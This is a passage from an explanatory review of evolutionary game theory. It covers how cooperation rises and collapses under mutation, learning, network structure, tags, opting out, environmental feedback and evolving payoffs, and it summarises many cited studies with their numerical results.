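Similar oscillations can occur with only two players and no births or deaths. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, modelled two people who learn to play the same ten-round game, with κ = 0.8. Each keeps a score A for ALLC, ALLD and TFT and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e^(βA), where β measures how strongly the scores affect the choice. After a batch of n games, the player updates every score by the rule

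new A = (1 − λ) × old A + average payoff.

The average payoff is what the strategy would have earned per round against the opponent's choices in that batch. The memory-loss parameter λ makes older games count for less.

Memory loss has much the same effect as mutation. Without memory loss, learning from very large batches leads to ALLD. A little memory loss produces a limit cycle, and more makes the players spiral into a steady mixture. If the batches are small, however, each player estimates the other's probabilities inaccurately. For example, a player who chooses TFT with probability one half may easily choose it in seven out of ten games. These errors keep pushing both players away from the steady mixture.

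With β = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and batches of ten games, the probability of playing TFT kept oscillating, although it would have settled down under error-free learning. The size of the swings was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the batch size, so batch size has the same role as population size in the evolutionary model. The predicted spectrum was very accurate for moderate and large batches and reasonably accurate for batches of ten, but it failed when players updated after every game. The cycles also survived when the two players updated at different times.

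Galla also found that when memory loss was very low, players who used small batches mostly played TFT, while those who used large batches mostly defected. Small and large populations differ in the same way when mutation is rare. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) reports that sampling drives oscillations in group games too.

In the learning model, the oscillations are in each player's probabilities of choosing the strategies, not in the strategies' shares of an evolving population. The model also assumes that players can see which strategy their opponent chose. In a real game they would see only moves, and ALLC and TFT make identical moves against a cooperator. The oscillations also depend on players learning from strategies they didn't use. When Galla tried a more general learning rule, with parameters roughly in line with those fitted to human experiments, the oscillations disappeared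 if players gave too little weight to what those strategies would have earned.

### How to tell a quasi-cycle from a noisy limit cycle

The most direct test is still to enlarge the population, with the mutation rate and payoffs fixed, and see whether the swings shrink. The result is less clear near the boundary between quasi-cycles and limit cycles, because in a finite system one changes gradually into the other. Boland, Galla and McKane (2008), in *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise*, studied a chemical reaction that can produce either. As they approached the boundary from the quasi-cycle side, the predicted peak in the spectrum grew without limit. Simulations with a system size of 100,000 also began to show extra peaks at multiples of the main frequency, an early sign of the limit cycle.

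Another test is how much the size of the swings varies. According to a theorem by Baxendale and Greenwood, used in *A Kuramoto coupling of quasi-cycle oscillators* (2015), a weakly damped quasi-cycle behaves like a steady rotation multiplied by a random process that keeps returning to zero. Its amplitude is therefore below half its average about 18 per cent of the time and above one and a half times its average about 17 per cent. The amplitude of a limit cycle with weak noise stays nearly constant.

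Quasi-cycles and limit cycles also differ in how often each share of a strategy occurs. A quasi-cycle gives a bell-shaped distribution around the steady mixture. A limit cycle often gives two peaks, because the population spends more time near the turning points. Pineda-Krch, Blok and colleagues (2007) tested for this difference in simulated predator and prey populations in *A tale of two cycles*. The better of their two statistical tests accepted a bell shape for 96 to 97 per cent of the quasi-cycle series and none of the limit-cycle series. Applying the test to strategy shares needs more care because shares cannot fall below zero. A large quasi-cycle around a 10 per cent share of defectors would have a lopsided distribution, and the test could misclassify it as a limit cycle.

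How long an oscillation stays regular also helps distinguish a limit cycle from a quasi-cycle. In a limit cycle, the dynamics correct changes in amplitude but not changes in timing. *Stable limit cycles perturbed by noise* (Louca, 2015) shows that the timing therefore drifts at random, and more slowly in larger populations because the noise is weaker. *Coherence of oscillations in the weak-noise limit* (Remlein, Weissmann and Seifert, 2022) measures persistence as ω times the correlation time and finds that, for a noisy limit cycle, it grows in proportion to the size of the system. In a quasi-cycle, correlations fade at the rate γ, which doesn't depend on N. An oscillation that stays regular for five cycles with 10,000 players and 50 cycles with 100,000 is therefore probably a limit cycle.

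Applying this test to a single population is riskier. Pineda-Krch and colleagues suggest measuring the correlation between the series and a delayed copy of itself, and classifying the series as a quasi-cycle if the oscillation in this correlation has fallen below 0.05 after one period. They describe this as a rule of thumb from one model. It would misclassify the quasi-cycles of Bladon and colleagues, where about 13 per cent of the oscillation remains after one period at μ = 0.01, and 87 per cent at μ = 0.002.

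A peak in the power spectrum doesn't show whether chance alone sustains a cycle, because both kinds of cycle produce one. *Endogenous Quasicycles and Stochastic Coherence in a Closed Endemic Model* (2010) reports cases in an epidemic model where the spectrum had a peak even though the correlations faded without oscillating. Pineda-Krch and colleagues estimate that detecting a cycle reliably from a spectrum requires at least 25 periods. They also warn that a regularly changing environment can mimic either kind of cycle.

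Few real records are long enough to identify a quasi-cycle. In *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics*, Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues (2026) modelled cooperators and defectors harvesting a shared resource. They proved that an infinite population cannot keep cycling in this model, so noise must sustain the oscillations in their simulations. They then fitted the model to the spectra of fish catches from different countries. The records cover about 63 years. In 162 of the 173 series, the strongest frequency was the lowest the record could show, one cycle over the whole period. In the other 11, it corresponded to two cycles. The model can reproduce these spectra, but one or two cycles are too few to show that the catches follow a quasi-cycle or any other kind of cycle.

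## Is mutation needed, and does more of it harm cooperation?

Cooperation can keep rising and falling without mutation, but only if something else stops strategies from dying out. Whether more mutation harms cooperation depends mainly on which strategies are available. More mutation tends to lower average cooperation when players on a network can only cooperate or defect, and it can raise the average when they can also reciprocate or punish. But a higher average doesn't necessarily mean fewer collapses, and most studies of the mutation rate measure only the average.

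In a finite, well-mixed population, both the switching in the neutral model and the cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC need mutation to keep repeating, because players can't copy a strategy that has died out.

### How one defector can keep flipping its neighbours

Nowak and May's 1992 grid model has neither mutation nor randomness. Players play the simplified spatial game with their eight neighbours and with themselves, add up the payoffs, and then all simultaneously copy the highest scorer nearby. At b = 1.3, a lone defector among cooperators starts a two-step cycle, compared with a three-step cycle on Kim and colleagues' grid.

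1. The defector earns 8 × 1.3, or 10.4. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so all eight neighbours copy the defector.
2. The defectors now form a three-by-three block. Those at the corners earn 6.5 and those in the middle of each side earn 3.9. Each of these eight players has a cooperating neighbour who earns at least 7, so they all return to cooperation. The central player has only defecting neighbours and keeps defecting.

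The grid is then back where it started. The same cycle occurs for any b between 1.125 and 1.4.

Such flips are local, and overall cooperation can stay steady while they continue. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance describe larger patterns in Nowak and May's model that keep changing even though the share of cooperators always approaches the same value for some values of the temptation to defect.

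Wu, Fu and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, proved for a large class of games that when selection is infinitely strong, a population on any network eventually repeats a cycle or settles down almost everywhere. But a highly symmetric starting pattern can delay this for a very long time. A 99 by 99 grid has 2^9801 possible arrangements, so a simulation may end long before the pattern repeats.

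### What happens when players update one at a time

The two-step cycle works only if all the neighbours switch together. In 1993, Huberman and Glance argued that this makes such patterns a poor guide to real populations, where players seldom all act at the same time. They started with one defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, the grid still had an elaborate symmetrical pattern after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about 100 generations.

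They report that defection always took over if the starting grid contained at least one defector. This can't be true at every temptation b. At b = 1.1, a lone defector earns 8.8, but each of its neighbours is also next to a cooperator who earns 9, so none of them copies the defector, whatever the order of updating. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that cooperators and defectors can coexist under one-at-a-time updating too. That doesn't show that the flips occur under that updating, because two strategies can coexist without oscillating.

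Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied cases between everyone updating together and one player updating at a time, and found evidence of an abrupt transition. Huberman and Glance also tested one-at-a-time updating in which players reacted to outdated scores, and found that more cooperation survived when the delay was longer.

### Oscillation without mutation or a common clock

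Differences between players can keep cooperation oscillating even when only one player updates at a time. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) models a population in which everyone plays against everyone else, but players can have different payoffs for the same outcome. At each step, one player copies the strategy of the highest earner in the population, and nobody mutates.

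Their example has 100 players of four types and starts with 35 cooperators. Depending on the order in which players updated, the population either settled down or kept fluctuating between 37 and 63 cooperators. One run of 100,000 steps spent most of its time moving between 37 and 38 cooperators.

This happens because of the payoffs. With 37 cooperators, the highest earner can be a cooperator with 49.4 points, against 48.3 for a defector, so the next defector to update starts cooperating. With 38 cooperators, the defector earns 49.2 and the cooperator 48.1, so the next cooperator to update defects. If all the players of the best-paid defecting types happen to switch, the remaining defectors earn less, and the number of cooperators can climb to 63 before a defector earns the most again.

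Lasting fluctuations under this rule require some players with payoffs like those in the snowdrift game, who do better by doing the opposite of what others do. Fu and Ramazi proved that a population made up only of prisoner's dilemma players always settles down, even if their payoffs differ.

Adding a third strategy to a prisoner's dilemma on a network can prevent any one strategy from taking over. In 2009, Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and György Szabó simulated ALLC, ALLD and TFT on networks where everyone had four neighbours, and found both oscillating and steady mixtures. A strategy that disappears from one part of a network can survive elsewhere and spread back through copying, which partly replaces mutation's role of reintroducing lost strategies in a well-mixed population.

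### What mutation does when nobody imitates

Mutation in both directions at the same rate pulls a population towards an even split. If fewer than half the players cooperate, this alone raises average cooperation. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, calculated the effect exactly for players who don't imitate. Instead, each player compares its payoff with what it would have earned from the other action. If Φ is average cooperation without mutation, average cooperation with mutation is

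(1 − 2μ)Φ + μ.

Here μ is the chance of mutating to each of the two actions, so a player acts at random with probability 2μ. In a donation game with a cost of 1 and a selection intensity of 2, Φ is 12 per cent. Cooperation rises linearly with μ, to 20 per cent at μ = 0.1 and 50 per cent at μ = 0.5, because players choose at random more often, not because they resist defection better.

The formula requires the gain from defecting to be the same whatever the others do. This is true of the donation game but not of Axelrod's payoffs.

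Because the players don't copy each other, their choices are independent in the long run. With 100 players and μ = 0.1, the share of cooperators would usually stay within about 4 percentage points of its average. Mutation raises cooperation here without causing population-wide collapses.

### Why mutation can harm cooperation on networks

Cooperators on a network often survive by clustering, and mutation puts defectors inside their clusters. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2018), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, measured the harm to cooperation among about 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. One player at a time compared its total payoff with a random neighbour's, possibly copied that neighbour's strategy, and then switched to the opposite strategy with probability μ.

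| Network | Average cooperation, μ = 0 | Average cooperation, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal numbers of links | 58% | 41% |
| Square grid | 55% | 28% |
| Scale-free, starting with 20% cooperators | 19% | About 48% |
| Scale-free, starting with 80% cooperators | 97% | About 48% |

Ichinose and colleagues conclude that mutation always has a negative effect. Their simulations don't fully support this, because mutation more than doubled average cooperation on scale-free networks that started with few cooperators. Without mutation, 407 of 500 such runs ended with everyone defecting and 93 with everyone cooperating. Mutation lets a population leave either state, so it helps cooperation recover after dying out but reduces it once everyone cooperates.

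They also call scale-free networks the most vulnerable, but they didn't test all the networks under the same conditions. Their payoffs amount to a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 201 on the grid and random networks, but only 5 on the scale-free ones. Selection was also 100 times stronger on the first two. On scale-free networks, the long-run average clearly no longer depended on the starting population.

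Ichinose and colleagues interpret this as steady coexistence between cooperators and defectors. Their method for finding resting points averages the chances of gaining and losing a cooperator. It predicted 14 per cent cooperation, but the simulations produced 48 per cent. They attribute such errors to the method not tracking whether hubs are cooperating. An average of 48 per cent could also come from runs that switch between high and low cooperation, so only the individual runs could show whether coexistence was steady.

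### Why mutation can help reciprocators

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) reports that mutation greatly benefited cooperation in a well-mixed population playing a repeated game. Players used reactive strategies, which set one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates and another after the partner defects. With probability μ, a player adopted a random reactive strategy. Otherwise, it compared payoffs with a random role model.

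With 100 players, average cooperation was highest at a mutation rate (μ) of about 0.01 to 0.03. At benefit-to-cost ratios below 2, there was little cooperation when mutation was rare but substantial cooperation at μ = 0.01. At μ = 1, all players choose at random and cooperation averages 50 per cent. As μ falls, cooperation first drops almost to zero, then jumps to nearly 100 per cent at around μ = 0.1, and drops again at around μ = 0.0001.

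A smaller version of the model, with ALLC, ALLD and generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), shows why mutation helps. GTFT always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. With a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.7 and a 10 per cent chance of forgiveness, GTFT does better than ALLD only once it makes up about 26 per cent of the population. Mutation makes that share easier to reach by continually supplying GTFT players.

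Mutation also protects GTFT once GTFT has spread. Without defectors, ALLC can replace GTFT by drift, just as it can replace TFT. A few mutant defectors give GTFT an advantage, because an ALLC player loses 0.7 in each encounter with a defector and a GTFT player loses only 0.07. If 3 per cent of players defect, an ALLC player who compares itself with a GTFT player switches with probability 55 per cent, while a GTFT player who compares itself with an ALLC player switches with probability 45 per cent.

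Tkadlec and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the strategy set. With only ALLD and GTFT, the rise and fall of cooperation at intermediate mutation rates disappeared. When they replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. Rare mutation is therefore harmful in the three-strategy model because it gives ALLC time to replace GTFT.

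This removes much of the apparent conflict with the network results. In Ichinose and colleagues' model, cooperators can't respond to defection, so a mutant defector damages the clusters that protect them. In the repeated game, a mutant defector gives reciprocators an advantage over players who would let defectors spread.

### How exploration can help when players punish

Mutation plays a similar role when players can punish defectors, even without repeated games. Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, simulated 100 players who met in random groups of five. A cooperator paid 1 into a common pool, which was tripled and divided equally among the group. Punishers also contributed, and paid 0.3 to fine each defector 1. Players copied anyone who earned more, but with probability μ they chose a strategy at random.

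Each contributor gets back 0.6 of its payment, so defecting saves 0.4. The fines outweigh this saving once punishers exceed about 10 per cent of the population. Ordinary cooperators then do best, because they benefit from the punishment without paying for it.

When mutation is rare, cooperators replace punishers by drift and defectors replace cooperators. Mutation at rate μ keeps the average share of each strategy at μ/3 or more, so punishers average more than 10 per cent of the population when μ is above 0.3. At a μ of about 0.2, Traulsen and colleagues found two stable mixtures, one mostly defectors and the other mostly cooperators, and chance could move the population between them. At μ = 0.5, only the cooperative mixture remained.

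These mutation rates are very high, and the benefit depends on punishers being available. When everyone had to take part and nobody could punish, defectors won at every mutation rate.

### Why it matters which mutations can occur

Most of these models let a mutant adopt any strategy with equal probability. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) compares this with a more restricted pattern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the eight strategies specifies a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection, and under the restricted pattern a mutation can change only one of these three.

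With unrestricted mutation, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities, and ALLD was more common only when selection was very strong. With the restricted pattern, ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower intensity, and the population spent less time cooperating. Mutation was rare in both cases, so the difference came from which mutants could appear.

The restriction prevents ALLD from mutating directly into TFT, because the two differ in their first move and their response to cooperation. It also prevents ALLC from mutating directly into ALLD, because those two differ in all three choices. This removes one direct route to cooperation and one away from it, so the overall effect would be hard to guess without calculating it.

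Even with two strategies, unequal mutation rates can change which strategy is more common. In the earlier well-mixed example with a slight payoff bias, the population spent 2.8 times as long defecting as cooperating. If defectors mutated three times as often as cooperators, it would spend slightly more time cooperating. García and Traulsen show that the right ratio of mutation rates can offset any disadvantage in the game unless selection is infinitely strong, although the ratio may have to be very large.

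A different pattern of mutation can favour cooperation. In the repeated games that Nowak simulated in 2026, each probability of cooperating in a mutant's strategy had a one-third chance of being close to 1, a one-third chance of being close to 0, and was otherwise random. Removing this bias towards the extremes greatly reduced payoffs. The high levels of cooperation in his simulations therefore depend on the kind of mutation as well as its rate.

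### More cooperation can come with more collapses

Average cooperation and the frequency of collapses can change separately. In the neutral model, for example, average cooperation is 50 per cent at every mutation rate, but collapses are much rarer when mutation is rare.

If cooperative spells last C generations on average, defecting spells last D, and the population switches quickly between them, it cooperates for a share C/(C + D) of the time. Cooperation collapses on average once every C + D generations.

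| Mutation | Cooperative spell | Defecting spell | Time cooperating | Collapses per million generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10,000 generations | 190,000 generations | 5% | 5 |
| More frequent | 2,000 generations | 500 generations | 80% | 400 |

More mutation makes cooperation much more common here, but each cooperative spell is shorter and collapses are 80 times as frequent.

Most of the studies above report only averages, and *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does the same. It studies public goods games in overlapping groups and counts cooperation as favoured if its long-run average exceeds 50 per cent. A population that is always 60 per cent cooperators would meet that condition, and so would one that switches between extremes and cooperates 60 per cent of the time.

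Nowak also measured how long cooperation and defection last in a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of only about 1.05, where strategies respond to both players' previous moves. A cooperative spell began when cooperation rose above 90 per cent and ended when it fell below 70 per cent. A defecting spell began when cooperation fell below 10 per cent and ended when it rose above 30 per cent. The gaps between the starting and ending thresholds kept small fluctuations from counting as collapses.

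With 100 players, more mutation always shortened spells of cooperation, yet average cooperation was highest at an intermediate mutation rate. Spells of defection shortened far more, from about 270,000 generations when mutation was rare to a few hundred at a mutation rate (μ) of about 0.005, so mutation helped this small population recover from defection.

With 1,000 players, mutation could also prolong cooperation. Cooperative spells were longest at a μ of about 0.0003, lasting about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as when mutation was rare. Nowak attributes this to a larger population's ability to maintain a more varied mix of reciprocators, which slows the drift towards ALLC. With stronger selection, populations of this size spent over 90 per cent of their time cooperating at any μ between about 0.0003 and 0.04.

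Nowak writes both that cooperation is "never fully stable" and that it is "generally stable" in his model, using "stable" in two senses. His game has equilibria in which everyone cooperates, whereas full cooperation is generally unstable in the punishment model. But a population can drift away from those equilibria. Even the longest average spell of cooperation, 50,000 generations, would allow many collapses in his runs of 100 million generations.

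## How do these compare with instabilities from other sources?

Cooperation can also rise and fall because a shared resource runs down, because players can opt out, because defectors acquire the marks that cooperators use to recognise one another, or because the payoffs themselves evolve. Depletion and opting out can produce cycles without mutation, chance or a network. Cycles involving marks need a steady supply of mutants, like the cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC. Evolving payoffs can cause a collapse that never reverses.

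### When defectors use up what cooperators restore

*An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) adds a shared resource to the replicator equation. Cooperators restore the resource and defectors deplete it. Its state, n, runs from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full) and determines the payoffs. When n is 1, the game is the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's numbers. When n is 0, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting swap, so cooperating is always better. In between, each payoff is a weighted average of its values in these two games.

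If cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors deplete it, the equations are

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1),

where x is the share of cooperators, and a small ε means that strategies change quickly compared with the resource.

1. With the resource below half, cooperation pays and cooperators spread.
2. Once they exceed one third of the population, the resource recovers.
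3. With the resource above half, defection pays and cooperators decline.
4. Once they fall below one third, the resource shrinks again.

Cooperation can oscillate with only two strategies because the resource also changes. The share of cooperators can therefore rise from a given level at one time and fall from the same level at another, depending on the resource.

These cycles are closed loops rather than limit cycles, with a different loop for each starting point. Small loops take about 9.4√ε units of time, or about 3 when ε is 0.1.

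The closed loops depend on the exact symmetry between the two sets of payoffs. Let the subscript 1 mark the payoffs with a full resource and 0 those with an exhausted one. If defection is always better at 1 and cooperation always better at 0, the swings grow when

(P₁ − S₁)(R₀ − T₀) > (T₁ − R₁)(S₀ − P₀).

The left side is the product of the gains from following a change that everyone else has already made, and the right side is the product of the gains from being the first to change. In one of the paper's examples, these products are 0.375 and 0.125. The population then moves ever closer to the four extreme combinations of strategy and resource, and stays near each one longer each time. Each round eventually lengthens by a factor equal to the ratio of the products, here 3, so a round of 100 time units would be followed by rounds of about 300 and then 900. In another example, the products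 are 1.5 and 2.85, and the population spirals into a steady mixture.

Weitz and colleagues found lasting oscillations only when depletion of the resource made cooperation the better choice, whatever others did. If the game remains a prisoner's dilemma after depletion, everyone ends up defecting and the resource stays exhausted. The same happens if cooperation is then the better choice only when others cooperate too. Recovery in the model therefore depends on the assumption that scarcity removes the dilemma.

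How fast a resource changes can determine whether cooperation oscillates when the resource regrows or decays by itself, though not in this model. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, studied such resources, including fish stocks and pollutants, and found lasting cycles only if the environment changed slowly enough compared with the strategies. A fast-changing environment probably curbs defectors before their numbers overshoot.

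The imitation rule also matters. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) obtains limit cycles after replacing the copying rule behind the replicator equation, in which the chance of copying rises linearly with the payoff gap. Lin and Weitz (2019) also found oscillations in simulations of individual players, with waves of cooperation spreading across space.

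### Irregular bursts in a poor environment

Environmental feedback can also produce irregular bursts. Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback*, simulated a grid of 160,000 sites, each empty or occupied by a cooperator or a defector. Players earn the average payoff from a donation game with their four neighbours, in which the benefit is 1 and the cost 0.3. A player with payoff π dies, when its turn comes, with probability

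1/(1 + n e^(10π)).

In a poor environment (n = 0.01), a cooperator surrounded by cooperators has an 8 per cent chance of dying, while a defector surrounded by defectors has a 99 per cent chance. Tight clusters of cooperators can therefore grow where almost everyone else dies. As they grow, the environment improves and the population expands. But a defector surrounded by cooperators has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying, so defectors invade the clusters and the environment deteriorates again.

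Bursts occurred with and without mutation, at unpredictable intervals. When the environment responded quickly, average population size and environmental quality were highest at mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.1, where the bursts were also most regular. The share of cooperators among living players rose with the mutation rate and had no such peak, so measuring only that share would miss the effect.

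When the environment changed more slowly, the same model could settle down after an unpredictable number of large bursts, with each peak lower than the last until small clusters of cooperators persisted at a steady level. When the cost of cooperating was 0.4 instead of 0.3, Chen and colleagues found no such steady state at any combination of mutation rate and environmental speed they tried.

### When players can opt out

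Mutual defection can also end when players are free to refuse to take part. In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) studied a game in which N randomly chosen players are invited to join a group. Cooperators pay 1 into a common pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among everyone in the group, including defectors, who pay nothing. Loners stay out and receive a small fixed income σ, which is more than players earn in a group of defectors but less than they earn in a group of cooperators.

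Defectors do better than cooperators in large groups, and loners do better than defectors once there is little left to exploit. Cooperators can then replace loners because groups become small. If r is 3, a player who pays 1 into a group of five gets back only 0.6 of it, but in a group of two gets back 1.5. With z as the share of loners, a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's is

(r/N)(1 + z + z² + … + z^(N − 1)) − 1 − (r − 1)z^(N − 1).

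For r = 3 and N = 5, this is positive once loners exceed about 46 per cent of the population.

Within any group, defectors still earn more than cooperators, but cooperators can earn more on average across groups because more of them are in groups with many cooperators. Suppose r is 5 and there are two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. In the first group cooperators earn 3 and defectors 4, while in the second they earn 0 and 1. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

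Under the replicator equation, loners dominate if r is at most 2, and cooperation appears only in brief bursts. Each burst starts and ends with a population of loners, so a new burst requires a small disturbance such as a mutation. If r is above 2, the three strategies follow closed loops, as in the symmetric resource model. Every strategy earns σ on average over a full loop, so the players gain nothing from the public goods game.

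Hauert and colleagues also changed how players update their strategies. Simulations with 5,000 players showed stable oscillations when players copied any randomly chosen role model who earned more, but the oscillations died away when players switched to whatever strategy was currently best. Imitation can therefore affect whether the option to leave produces a lasting cycle or a steady mixture.

The last step of the cycle, in which cooperators replace loners, is fragile. In the loner game, a cooperator who finds nobody to play with earns the same as a loner. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (Takesue, 2025) replaces loners with players who solve the problem for themselves, as someone might respond to climate change by moving somewhere safer. A cooperator who meets such a player bears the whole cost of the joint solution and earns less than the other player. Rare cooperators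 therefore cannot return in a well-mixed population, and everyone ends up relying on individual solutions.

On a grid, the three strategies could replace one another in moving spirals, and for some payoffs cooperators took over completely when there was no mutation. A mutation rate of only 0.00000001 could reduce cooperation, often from 100 per cent to zero. Mutant defectors entered the clusters of cooperators and stopped them from expanding, and players with individual solutions then replaced the defectors. Mutation causes a lasting collapse in this model, whereas in the neutral model it also allows recovery.

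### When cooperators recognise one another by a mark

A tag is a visible mark, such as an accent or a style of dress, that players use to decide whom to help. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) models 100 players, each with a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. A player helps another only if the difference between their tags is no larger than its own tolerance. Helping lowers the player's score by 0.1 and raises the other player's by 1. After three chances to help, each player compares its score with a random player's and copies that player's tag and tolerance if that player scored higher.

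Most players soon have nearly the same tag. Suppose they have tags of 0.50 and tolerances of 0.03, and a mutant appears with a tag of 0.52 and a tolerance of 0.005. The other players help the mutant, but it does not help them. Over three rounds it earns 3.0 on average, compared with their 2.7, so others copy it. Donations fall sharply while the old and new groups coexist, then recover once the new group makes up about 75 to 80 per cent of the population, because its members share a tag and help one another.

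Tolerance then drifts upwards until another mutant can exploit the group. On average, it rises from 0.010 when a group becomes dominant to 0.027 when the group loses dominance. Despite the repeated collapses, players helped in 73.6 per cent of encounters across 30 runs of 30,000 generations. With two chances to help per generation instead of three, they helped in only 4.3 per cent.

Traulsen and Schuster (2003), in *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation*, traced the oscillations to a bias in mutation. Tolerance cannot fall below zero in the original model, so 50.0 per cent of tolerance mutations raise it and only 39.8 per cent lower it. They simplified the model to an infinite population with two tags, in which players help either everyone or only those with their own tag. The population settled on one tag unless there was a drift towards tolerance, which made the tags replace each other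 in a regular cycle. At low rates of drift, the cycle's frequency rose in proportion to the rate.

When helping adds 1 to the recipient's payoff and takes 0.1 from the helper's, an intolerant blue player can invade a red population once more than 90 per cent of the reds are tolerant. If 1 per cent of intolerant players become tolerant at each step, drift brings a wholly intolerant population to that point in about 230 steps, or about 460 steps at half that rate.

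A serious objection to the original model is that players with identical tags must help each other. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, let tolerance fall slightly below zero, so that a player could refuse to help anyone. Donations fell from 73.6 to 1.48 per cent. In their reply, Riolo and colleagues reproduced this result but found that cooperation could survive if mutation produced fewer players who never helped. They accepted that free-riders can invade any one group but argued that a more reliable group can then replace it.

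*Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) included such free-riders from the start. Each of K tags can belong to cooperators, who help everyone with the same tag, or to defectors, who help nobody. Red-tagged defectors replace red-tagged cooperators. A lone blue cooperator then earns the same as the red defectors, because it has nobody to help and nobody to exploit it. If a second blue cooperator appears by chance, the two earn more than the defectors and blue cooperators can take over, until a blue defector appears.

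In a large population with rare mutation and weak selection, cooperators are more common than defectors on average if

b/c > 1 + 2μ_s/μ_t,

where μ_s is the rate of mutations that change only the strategy and μ_t is the rate of those that change both strategy and tag. If a mutant is equally likely to take any combination of strategy and tag, this becomes

b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

The required b/c ratio is 3 with two tags, about 1.22 with ten, and close to 1 with very many. It is much higher if separate genes control the tag and the strategy, because two mutations must then coincide. With a tag of ten genetic bits and a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit, b/c would have to exceed about 200.

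A new tag can make recovery far faster, because cooperators who carry it do not have to outcompete defectors who are exploiting them. Recovery in the earlier well-mixed donation game could take billions of steps. Under the same conditions, the wait is about 290,000 steps if cooperators with a new tag appear once in 10,000 steps.

### When the payoffs evolve too

Players can also undermine cooperation by making it more rewarding. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, simulated populations of 100 players in an infinitely repeated donation game. Mutations could change a player's strategy, which depended on both players' previous moves, or its payoffs. A larger benefit always came with a larger cost, according to

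b = γc + k.

With γ = 1.25 and starting values of b = 3 and c = 1, k is 1.75. The table shows the payoffs as the cost increases.

| Cost c | Benefit b | Payoff from mutual cooperation, b − c | b/c | Defector's payoff relative to mutual cooperation, b/(b − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Cooperators get higher payoffs at each step, so selection favours the increase in b and c as long as most players cooperate. But the benefit-to-cost ratio falls, which makes defection relatively more attractive. Once c exceeds about 2.3, b/c is below 2, and win-stay, lose-shift can no longer resist a few defectors. In the simulations, defection replaced cooperation, and average payoffs often fell even though mutual cooperation would have yielded more than before.

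Nothing in this process restores the original payoffs. In a population of defectors, nobody incurs the cost of cooperating, so a high cost is no longer a disadvantage. Cooperative strategies become less common overall and stay that way, but the published curves show shares across 100,000 simulated populations, so a single population could still return to cooperation for a while.

The result depends on how benefits and costs are linked. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised the benefit but not the cost. When costs rose faster than benefits for the player who carried the mutation, populations became more cooperative although cooperation brought a lower payoff. Stewart and Plotkin also let exploited cooperators recover part of the lost benefit. After cooperation collapsed, the prisoner's dilemma turned into a snowdrift game, and players took turns cooperating.

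### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with those from earlier sections. "Needs" lists what each mechanism requires to keep repeating or, for evolving payoffs, to happen once.

| Case | Trigger | Strategies | Needs | Timing | What sets the wait | Does cooperation recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copying | A mutant's strategy takes over by drift | 2 | Mutation, small population | Irregular | Mutation rate | Yes, as fast as it fell |
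| Copying a role model's links | A defector exploits dense links | 2 | Mutation, finite population, changing network | Irregular | Mutation rate and density of links | Yes, when cooperators form a separate cluster |
| Influential node | The node defects among cooperators | 2 | Network with one-way links; mutation only to prevent a fixed repeating pattern | Irregular | Changes among the node's neighbours | Yes, within about ten steps |
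| Hubs with fixed links | A hub mutates at the right moment | 2 | Mutation, network | Irregular steps and spikes | Mutations of particular hubs | Sometimes only to another level |
| Leaders with changing links | A leader defects | 2 | Changing network; random strategy changes to keep collapses coming | Irregular | How often something disturbs a leader | Often, after several swings, but not from universal defection without mutation |
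| Jumps between ALLD, TFT and ALLC | ALLC drifts into a TFT population | 3 | Mutation, finite population | Irregular | Mutation rate, rounds, population size, κ | Yes, through TFT |
| Limit cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC | ALLC gains on TFT | 3 | Mutation, very large population | Regular | Mutation rate and κ | Yes, every cycle |
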